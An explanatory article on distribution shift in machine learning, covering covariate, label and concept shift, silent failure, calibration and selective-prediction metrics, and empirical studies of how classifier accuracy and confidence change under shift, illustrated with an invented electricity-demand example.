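# How learned predictors behave after the data distribution changes

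## Distribution shift and its kinds

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model learned from and the data people later use it on. It can arise when a bank fits a model of loan default to one decade's data and applies it in the next, or when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool developed on another hospital's patients. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers had studied the problem under many names, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They proposed the term "dataset shift" for every case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes differs between training and use. Recent papers mostly call this "distribution shift".

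### What a test score measures

A predictor is a function that takes an input x and outputs a prediction of an outcome y. A learning algorithm picks the function from a family of candidates. It works from example pairs of input and outcome, and it looks for the candidate with the smallest average loss on those pairs. The loss is a number for how bad one prediction is. In classification, where the outcome is one of several classes, it is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for numerical outcomes it is often the squared difference. Behind the examples stands a training distribution with density p(x, y), which fixes how often each combination of input and outcome turns up. The quantity that the developer really wants to be small is the expected loss over that distribution,

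R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy,

and the average over the training examples estimates it. With the 0-or-1 loss, R is simply the probability of a wrong answer.

A test score is a second estimate of the expected loss. The developer sets some pairs aside and computes the average loss on them after training. The algorithm never used those pairs, so it cannot have fitted their chance features, and a good score is therefore evidence about further pairs from the same distribution. But if another distribution replaces p(x, y) in the integral, the expected loss changes, and the old score puts no limit on the new value. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme case, a two-class task in which the probability of each label, at every input, becomes one minus its old value. The distribution of inputs is unchanged, but a predictor that was wrong 5 per cent of the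 time is now wrong 95 per cent of the time.

Storkey (2009) observes in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that textbook methods ignore distribution shift, assuming either that the conditions of training and use match or that a mismatch makes no difference.

In an invented country, electricity demand depends only on the day's temperature T. Up to 20 °C, demand is 50 − T gigawatts, because people heat less as the weather warms. Above 20 °C, people use more air conditioning as it gets hotter, and demand rises by 1 gigawatt per degree, from 30 at 20 °C to 45 at 35 °C. A utility has records of days between 0 and 20 °C and fits a straight line, a + bT, by least squares. The records lie exactly on 50 − T, so the fit gives a = 50 and b = −1, with zero error on both the records and test days from the same range.

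### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The joint probability of an input and an outcome can always be factored in two ways. The first multiplies the probability of the input by the probability of the outcome given that input, such as a temperature and then the demand at that temperature. The second multiplies the probability of the outcome by the probability of the input given that outcome, such as a disease and then its symptoms. Moreno-Torres and colleagues choose between them by causation, using the first where the input determines the outcome and the second where the outcome produces the input, as in most medical diagnosis. The standard kinds of shift are defined by which factor changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same division to foundation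 models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Storkey's example is the risk of lung cancer within five years, given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk associated with it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives as the typical case a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Other distributions can also change as a result of the shift in P(X). For a utility that predicts demand from temperature, a harsh winter brings more days of high demand, so P(Y) changes too. This is still covariate shift because the distribution of demand at each temperature has not changed.

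Storkey argues that covariate shift need not be harmful. If the learned relation is right, the prediction at one input doesn't depend on how often other inputs occur. The shift can be harmful when the predictor is too simple for the relation. Suppose the utility fitted a straight line to records spread evenly from 0 to 40 °C. Demand falls from 50 gigawatts at 0 °C to 30 at 20 °C and rises back to 50 at 40 °C, so the best line is flat at 40 gigawatts, with an average error of 5. In a year when most days are near 20 °C, the average error approaches 10, even though the records contain many such days.

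In 2000, Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by the ratio of its input's density in use to its density in training, so that the predictor fits best on the inputs it will receive in use. If all future days are between 0 and 20 °C, this weighting drops the hotter half of the records and recovers 50 − T exactly. Storkey sees the weighting more as a way to save computation than as a necessity. A model with a bend at 20 °C would have fitted all the records without weights.

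In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, an epidemic makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms, but the right prediction for a given patient still changes. Suppose 90 per cent of sick people and 10 per cent of healthy people have a certain symptom. When one person in a hundred is sick, about 8 per cent of those with the symptom have the disease; when ten in a hundred are sick, half of them do. This follows from Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X), in which P(Y|X) depends on the base rate P(Y). To correct the predictions, one can keep the learned P(X|Y) and substitute the new P(Y), which Storkey calls easy when the new base rate is known. Otherwise, one has to infer the base rate from the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use.

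In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, describe someone who reads property news while looking for an apartment. At first, articles on dwelling houses are relevant and articles on holiday homes are not. After buying a home, the reader starts planning a holiday and the relevance of the two topics is reversed, though the stream of articles is the same. A new editor with a different writing style would instead have changed the inputs, and a housing crisis that produced more articles on dwellings would have changed the frequency of the labels. In the electricity example, concept shift occurs if many households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, so that demand in the heating season becomes 60 − 1.5T.

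Definitions of concept shift differ on whether P(X) must stay fixed while P(Y|X) changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require this; Gama and colleagues do not. The looser definition is more practical, since real changes seldom leave the inputs unchanged, but taken literally it would make every label shift a concept shift, because a new base rate also changes P(Y|X). The two can be distinguished by P(X|Y), which stays fixed in label shift. In concept shift, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it, both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) change.

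Concept shift has a reputation as the hardest kind. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies models that estimate what students know, explains that concept shift changes P(Y|X), which is what a supervised model tries to estimate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* goes further and rules out any method that is robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between X and Y. That is surely right, given the flipped labels above, but it applies only to arbitrary changes. Real changes have causes, and someone who knows the cause can often infer a good deal about the new relation.

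How common each kind is depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in the inputs are more common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently. In tables of records, changes in P(Y|X) are more common, because the tables lack variables that affect Y. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded. If the utility had recorded the number of heat pumps, demand given temperature and heat pumps would have stayed the same, and the same event would count as a covariate shift.

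Shifts can also combine. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate and label shift are popular partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks. It studies a kind of shift that arises when one follows the other. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered the problem impossible to solve when the input distribution and the relation both change without restriction. A cold snap after the heat pumps arrive would be a mild instance of both changing. At −15 °C, the new law gives 82.5 gigawatts and the old line gives 65.

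New classes fit the scheme awkwardly. A classifier that learned only to tell cats from dogs will mislabel a fox as one or the other. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) classifies unseen classes as "semantic shift", which it contrasts with covariate shift, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates label shift with an added class. The second usage is defensible, since P(Y) for foxes has risen above zero. But the correction for label shift fails here because it reuses the learned P(X|Y), and the training data contain no foxes from which to learn one.

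### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

When data arrive as a stream, the same shift can come at different speeds. In examples from Gama and colleagues, a chemical plant's data change abruptly when a sensor is replaced with one calibrated differently, and incrementally, through many intermediate stages, when a sensor slowly wears out. Change can also be gradual, as when a reader moves to a new interest but keeps going back to the old one for a while. It can also recur, as with fashions and seasons. A single odd reading is an outlier and calls for no adaptation, though when it arrives it may look like the start of an abrupt change.

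Papers define "gradual" and "incremental" drift differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls a change gradual if it never exceeds a set size within a set period, and incremental if every step also leads away from the old concept and towards the new. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) defines incremental drift as a single data-generating process whose parameters shift little by little, and gradual drift as two such processes that coexist during the transition. If heat pumps spread house by house, the law for national demand would pass through a series of intermediate forms, with 55 − 1.25T at the halfway point, so the drift would be incremental under either definition.

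A regime change is an abrupt concept shift in a sequence, after which a different process generates the data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) measures the speed of a transition by the number of samples that arrive before the new concept is established. This unit is sensible because a predictor needs new examples to adapt. After an abrupt change it has none at first, so its predictions still rest on the relation it learned before the change. If an earlier concept recurs, the old examples may become useful again.

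### Inside and outside the training range

Shifts of all these kinds also differ in whether the new inputs fall where the training data were. The region where a distribution puts its probability is called its support. *Distribution shift*, a set of university lecture notes, contrasts a change from equal numbers of cats and dogs to nine dogs for every cat, which leaves the support as it was, with a change from photographs to clip art, which typically alters the whole distribution. Gaps in the support often come from the way people collect data. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so if it applies a fixed rule, it has no outcomes for a whole region of applicants. Reweighting cannot fill such a gap, because there are no examples in it to weight.

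An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a distribution other than the training distribution. The clearest case is an input from a region with no training data, such as a 35 °C day for the utility. The term is harder to apply to a single input within the training range, because a 5 °C day looks the same whether it comes from a mild year or a harsh one, and only the proportion of such days reveals the shift.

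The definitions above begin to fail outside the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a distribution determines its conditional probabilities only where it puts some probability. Elsewhere, any values of P(Y|X) are equally consistent with it. The training distribution therefore never fixed a relation at 35 °C with which to compare the new one. The heatwave counts as a covariate shift only because the example stipulates that the law always had a bend at 20 °C. The utility could not tell from its own records whether that was true or whether demand had followed 50 − T at every temperature until people bought air conditioners last spring.

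Chen and Xia match the two sets of inputs by optimal transport, which mostly pairs neighbours, and compare the outcomes within each pair. This gives a definite number that they can estimate from samples, even where the supports do not overlap. The number measures something slightly different, which is how much outcomes differ between matched inputs, and it does not recover the missing relation.

### The electricity example in four cases

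After training, a parametric predictor keeps only its fitted parameters, such as the 50 and −1 in the utility's line or the weights of a neural network. A memory-based predictor stores examples and bases each prediction on those most similar to the new input. The errors described below are the line's, and a predictor that looked up the nearest recorded days would make errors on other inputs.

| What changes | Kind of shift | Temperature | True demand (GW) | Prediction (GW) | Error (GW) |
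|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cold days than before, all within 0–20 °C | Covariate, inside the range | 5 °C | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Cold snap | Covariate, outside the range | −15 °C | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Heatwave | Covariate, outside the range | 35 °C | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Heat pumps change the law to 60 − 1.5T | Concept, inside the range | 10 °C | 45 | 40 | 5 |

The cold snap and the heatwave are each 15 degrees outside the training range, one below it and one above. The line predicts demand exactly in the cold snap but is 30 gigawatts too low in the heatwave. This is because the old relation between temperature and demand happens to continue below freezing but reverses above 20 °C, and the training records showed neither pattern. If every heater in the country had already been running at full power by −5 °C, demand would have levelled off at 55 gigawatts, and the same prediction of 65 would have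 been 10 too high.

With the heat pumps, the utility has seen every temperature many times before, but its forecast is still wrong. The error is 10 − 0.5T, which falls from 10 gigawatts at 0 °C to zero at 20 °C, where the old and new laws cross. The familiarity of an input is therefore not a reliable guide to whether the prediction is right. An alarm triggered by unusual temperatures would have gone off during the cold snap, when the forecast was perfect, but missed the errors caused by the heat pumps all winter.

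## Graceful degradation and silent failure

When heat pumps changed how electricity demand depended on temperature in the earlier example, the utility's forecasts became wrong and its temperature alarm did not go off. These are separate problems. The first is how fast a predictor's error grows as the distribution shifts, and the second is whether anything the operator monitors reveals that growth.

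A predictor degrades gracefully if its error grows gradually with the size of the shift. It fails silently if its error grows while every monitored signal stays normal. The usual signals are the incoming data and the predictor's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer being right. Outcomes are also a signal, but they can arrive late.

Error can grow gradually, either visibly or silently. As dirt builds up on a camera lens, an image classifier might make a few more mistakes each week while its confidence falls accordingly. But if people with a given income and credit history slowly become more likely to default, their applications look the same as before, so a lender's model gives them the same scores and the losses appear years later.

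A sharp failure may be easy to see. If someone replaces the utility's thermometer with one that reads in Fahrenheit, a 10 °C day enters the model as 50, and the line 50 − T predicts zero demand instead of 40 gigawatts. Because 50 is far outside the training range of 0 to 20, a simple range check on the inputs catches the error. The flipped labels described earlier cause a failure that is both sharp and silent, because the model's predictions and confidence don't change. No calculation on the model's inputs and outputs can detect this failure, so someone has to check the new labels.

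Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on the monitoring as well as the predictor. A utility that compares each forecast with the next day's metered demand would notice the effect of the heat pumps within a week or so of cold weather.

### Measuring calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the observed share of right answers, so that 80 per cent of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. The most common measure of the disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts N test cases into bins B₁, …, B_S by confidence, takes the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

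ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / N) · |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|.

The result depends on the choice of bins, especially when the test set is small. A model can also score a low value while making useless predictions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model which outputs the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score needs no bins and penalises uninformative predictions. In its simplest form it is the mean squared difference between the confidence cᵢ and rᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

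Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − rᵢ)².

Studies of classifiers usually apply the same formula to the probabilities of all the classes. The score equals uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. Resolution is the mean squared difference between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, and reliability is the mean squared calibration gap. Lower scores are better, so higher resolution improves a model's score.

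### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows this curve for an image classifier with 100 classes. The classifier was wrong on about 29 per cent of all cases, but on only about 6 per cent of the half with the highest confidence.

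The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. Order the cases from highest to lowest confidence, let e₍ᵢ₎ be 1 if the i-th answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let R_k be the error rate among the first k:

R_k = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ e₍ᵢ₎,  AURC = (1/N) Σₖ₌₁ᴺ R_k.

Lower values are better. If several cases have the same confidence, their order is arbitrary, so *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected R_k under a random order.

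A more accurate model tends to have a lower AURC simply because it makes fewer errors. Even the ideal ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one, has an AURC above zero when the error rate r is above zero. Its value is approximately

AURC* ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

Excess AURC is AURC − AURC*. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use it to compare models of different accuracy, because the error rate r alone determines AURC*. However, it does not fully correct for accuracy. A model with the same confidence on every case does not rank cases at all and has an AURC of r, but its excess AURC is 0.09 at a 10 per cent error rate and 0.25 at 30 per cent. Differences in excess AURC are therefore easiest to interpret between models with similar accuracy.

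### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three classifiers each get 900 of 1,000 cases right, with an average confidence of 0.9. After a shift, each gets 700 right. Their error has grown equally, so they can differ only in how well their confidence reflects that growth.

Model A now has a confidence of 0.9 on 500 cases and gets 450 of them right. It has a confidence of 0.5 on the other 500 and gets 250 right. Its average confidence has fallen to 0.7 overall, and is 0.76 on its right answers and 0.57 on its errors. Model B has a confidence of 0.9 on every case, and Model C has 0.7 on every case. The last two columns assume a system that answers only when confidence is above 0.8.

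| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Brier | AURC | Excess AURC | Cases answered | Right among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 500 | 90% |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 70% |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | – |

Model B fails silently. Its average confidence is the same as before the shift, and the system keeps answering every case while making three times as many errors. With Model C, the operator can tell from the fall in average confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 that something is wrong, and even how wrong. But the operator can't use confidence to decide which answers to trust, because every threshold accepts all of them or none. Only with Model A can the system keep answering half the cases at the old accuracy.

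A and C have the same ECE, and B and C have the same AURC, but all three have different Brier scores. The uncertainty term is 0.21 for each model. A's resolution lowers its score by 0.04 to 0.17, B's miscalibration raises its score by 0.04 to 0.25, and C's score stays at 0.21.

This matters for temperature scaling, the most popular repair. A neural classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by a constant T, which the developer chooses using held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the confidence. Because every case gets the same T, the method could turn Model B into Model C, but never into Model A. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same limit in experiments, where temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but did not narrow the gap between the model's selective accuracy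 and the ideal.

That gap also grew under shift, on artificially distorted data and on tissue images from a hospital system not in the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, concludes that abstaining no longer separated the easy inputs from the hard ones. So a threshold that meets its accuracy target in testing may miss it later. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) tests a classifier of retinal photographs with a threshold set for 95 per cent accuracy. On test images from its own collection, the classifier answered 88 per cent of cases and got 94.7 per cent of those right. It answered 67 per cent of cases from one outside collection, with 85.0 per cent accuracy, and 59 per cent from a second, with 66.5 per cent accuracy. The failure was not wholly silent,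 because the fall in coverage is visible without labels. But a clinic that trusted the threshold would have expected one in twenty answers to be wrong, when about one in three were wrong on the second outside collection.

### When the average hides a collapse

Average metrics can stay the same while accuracy falls sharply for one group of cases. Suppose a hospital's classifier is right for 810 of 900 adults and 90 of 100 children, always with a confidence of 0.9. The hospital then buys a new scanner, which produces clearer images of adults and worse ones of children. The classifier is now right for 855 of 900 adults and 45 of 100 children, still with a confidence of 0.9. Overall accuracy is still 90 per cent, and expected calibration error (ECE) is still zero, because all the cases fall in one bin whose accuracy matches its confidence. But the error rate for children has risen from 10 to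 55 per cent.

This case is hard because collecting fresh labels, the usual remedy for silent failure, does not solve it. The hospital could check all 1,000 diagnoses and find nothing wrong. To find the problem, it has to split the results by age, which requires a record of each patient's age and someone who thinks to use it. If the harm fell on a group that nobody had recorded, such as patients with a certain implant, the hospital could not find it this way.

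Errors can cancel across time in a similar way. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that calibration error did not grow steadily with the time since training, contrary to the paper's expectation. From one training date, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth, but the pattern was different from a second training date. Predictions can therefore look better calibrated when averaged over several days than they were on the individual days.

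### The 2019 test

Ovadia and colleagues knew of no earlier large comparison of confidence estimates under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, two sets of photographs (CIFAR-10, with ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000), newsgroup posts and 37 million online advertising records from Criteo. To shift the test data, they rotated or moved the digits and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to the photographs at five intensities each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each photo test set. They also replaced category values in the advertising data with random ones, increasing the probability of replacement in steps.

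The researchers compared an unadjusted network with temperature scaling, ensembles, and several approximate Bayesian methods, which represent uncertainty about the network's parameters. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities from ten networks trained from different random starting points. Dropout, one of the Bayesian methods, averages many predictions from a single network with random parts switched off each time.

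The table gives the 25th and 75th percentiles of each method's ECE over the shifted versions of the test set, which roughly correspond to a mild case and a bad one.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.057 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.141 |
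| Dropout | 0.021 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.116 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew, whatever the method. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble under mild corruption and much worse under severe corruption. The developer chooses the temperature to fit the error rate on clean images, and it stays fixed when the error rate rises. On the advertisements, temperature scaling was worse than no adjustment.

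Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Size alone does not explain the advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption. A plausible reason is that separately trained networks often agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging lowers confidence on the unfamiliar ones. On the advertising data, however, the ensemble led in Brier score and ranking, but its calibration error was no better than the unadjusted network's.

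### What has changed for image models

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, repeated the ImageNet test with 19 kinds of corruption and added two sets of natural photographs. Three older networks showed the 2019 pattern again. But three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell along with their accuracy as corruption grew. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

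This is less of an improvement than it seems. Shift still raised confidence relative to accuracy, but the newer networks started out underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2 per cent of clean images with an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was perhaps 77 per cent. If accuracy then drops by 16 points and confidence by only 9, the calibration gap shrinks to about 2 points, because the initial underconfidence partly cancels the model's failure to lower its confidence enough.

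Temperature scaling can improve calibration on clean images but worsen it on corrupted ones. It cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. This is probably because raising confidence to fit clean images removed the underconfidence that had been offsetting the effect of the shift.

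A network's calibration before the data changes depends on how its developers trained it. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that one network's calibration on CIFAR-10 was best after 60 of 200 epochs (passes through the training data). After that, accuracy improved only slightly while calibration error rose. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on images of skin lesions, calibration error again rose along with classification error, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers attribute the better behaviour on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, which a hospital rarely has.

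Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on natural shifts. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, they trained 420 models on eight tasks, with changes such as new scanners, new regions and different tissue stains. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and a separate test indicated that this was due to the pretraining, not the size of the model. This is compatible with the skin-lesion result, because a pretrained model's calibration error can grow as the shift increases and still be lower at every level of shift than that of a model trained from scratch.

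Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple improvement for single models. To fit the temperature, they used the usual data plus about a tenth as many photographs of textures unrelated to the task. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical images, but often worsened it on the original distribution. For ensembles, the photographs usually worsened calibration, and it worked better to scale each member on ordinary data before averaging. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated overall, so that part of the 2019 result still holds.

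More recent work has also found temperature scaling weak. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for Earth observation on images with added cloud. In one case with heavy cloud, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty usually grows away from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

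### Models for tables

Tabular foundation models take a table of labelled rows as input and predict the outcomes of new rows without changing their parameters. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. The shifted test sets differed from the labelled rows in repayment frequency, household poverty and region, respectively. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on the shifted test sets. This looks like graceful degradation, but each dataset had only one shifted test set, so the results cannot show how error grows with the size of the shift.

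AUROC also leaves the second question unanswered, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every predicted probability would not change it. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when conventional credit models were applied to a different period, their AUROC was 0.007 to 0.017 higher than on the original data, but their Brier scores were worse by almost 0.05. ECE was between 0.071 and 0.081, and recalibration removed 64 to 93 per cent of it. These models are the reverse of Model C, since they ranked borrowers as well as before but their probabilities were miscalibrated. Miscalibration probably explains only a small part of the worse Brier score, because a typical gap of 0.08 adds about 0.006 when squared. The rest is more likely to come from a change in the default rate, which alters the uncertainty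 term.

Evidence that tabular foundation models are well calibrated on familiar data is easier to find than evidence about their calibration on shifted data. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN, one of the best-known of these models, to numerical summaries of images and text. TabPFN had the best average rank for calibration among the methods compared, but the test involved no shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested TabPFN under shift but measured only how well it classified. TabPFN was less accurate than XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, under both covariate and concept shift, and the difference was smaller under covariate shift.

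Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, warn that PFNs can fail silently. Developers train these models on millions of synthetic tables, and in each table the same process generates the labelled rows and the new ones, so the training includes no examples of a shift between the two. One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on synthetic tables whose generating process changes over time. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets. Every shift that had harmed the original model also harmed the retrained one, and on three of the datasets the retrained model was measurably worse.

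## Does accuracy on past data predict accuracy after a shift?

A developer choosing between several models usually knows only how accurate each one is on past data. Accuracy often falls after a shift, but the model that was most accurate before is still the best choice if the models keep their ranking. Experiments on thousands of image classifiers suggest that the ranking holds after many shifts. After others, it no longer holds or even reverses.

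### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, and the models might have become fitted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for this by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took photographs from the original sources and repeated the original selection and labelling as closely as they could.

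Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their accuracy ranking hardly changed.

| Model | Test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
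| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well. In percentage points, accuracy on the new test was about 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 for ImageNet. Both slopes are above 1, so each extra point on the old test went with more than one extra point on the new test. But a more accurate model's error rate can grow by a larger factor. PyramidNet's nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while that of the random-features model, the weakest on CIFAR-10 in the table, less than doubled.

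Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance is too small a factor, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about a point. Overfitting to the old test images should have hurt the recent models most, because they followed a long series of adjustments to the same test, but they lost the least accuracy. The remaining explanation is that the new images were different, probably slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered their old ImageNet scores almost exactly.

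Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall in ImageNet accuracy to how the new images were selected. Recht's team had tried to match old and new images by selection frequency, the share of human workers who agreed that an image showed its class. The estimates of this frequency were noisy, so some images entered the new set with an estimate above their true value. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained. The models were therefore less fragile than they first seemed, though the correction concerns the size of the fall, not the models' ranking.

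### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. The shifts included satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Before plotting, they applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to each accuracy, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The transform maps 50 per cent to 0, 84.1 per cent to 1 and 97.7 per cent to 2, which spreads out differences near 100 per cent.

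On many of the shifts, the points then lay almost exactly on a line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 0.996 for the new ImageNet test and 0.984 for the satellite images. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, nearest-neighbour methods and random forests lay on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same distribution, moved a model along the line.

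A model can lie exactly on the line relating accuracy before and after the shift and still lose a lot of accuracy. If the line passes through zero with a slope of 0.7 on probit-scaled axes, a model with 97.7 per cent accuracy before the shift falls to 91.9 per cent, and one with 84.1 per cent falls to 75.8 per cent. The developer can predict how models will rank without data from the new distribution, but needs such data to find the slope.

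Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines occur. Suppose there are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and the input x is normally distributed around μy in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

The shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. Substituting these gives

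m′ = (α/γ) m + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The first term is a line through zero with slope α/γ. The second is how far the random direction Δ points along the classifier's weights θ, which is nearly always tiny in high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 0.01. All linear classifiers therefore lie close to the same line, provided the shift is unrelated to the features they use. If the shift affects exactly those features, the classifiers' ranking on past data may not hold afterward.

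### Models above the line

If most models lie on one line, a method that improves accuracy after the shift may simply have moved a model further along it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore defines effective robustness as the accuracy a model has beyond what the line predicts:

effective robustness = acc_new − β(acc_old),

where β is the fitted relation for models with no special robustness training. Using the ImageNet line above, a model with 80 per cent on the old test should get 68.6 on the new one. If it gets 72, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

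A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate after the shift than a model with none. For example, a model that scores 70 per cent on the old test and 60 on the new one is 2.5 points above the line, but a model on the line with 80 and 68.6 is much more accurate on both tests. The paper also measures relative robustness, which is how much a method raises a model's accuracy after the shift compared with the same model without it. Few of the 204 models tested scored well on both measures, and none scored highly on both.

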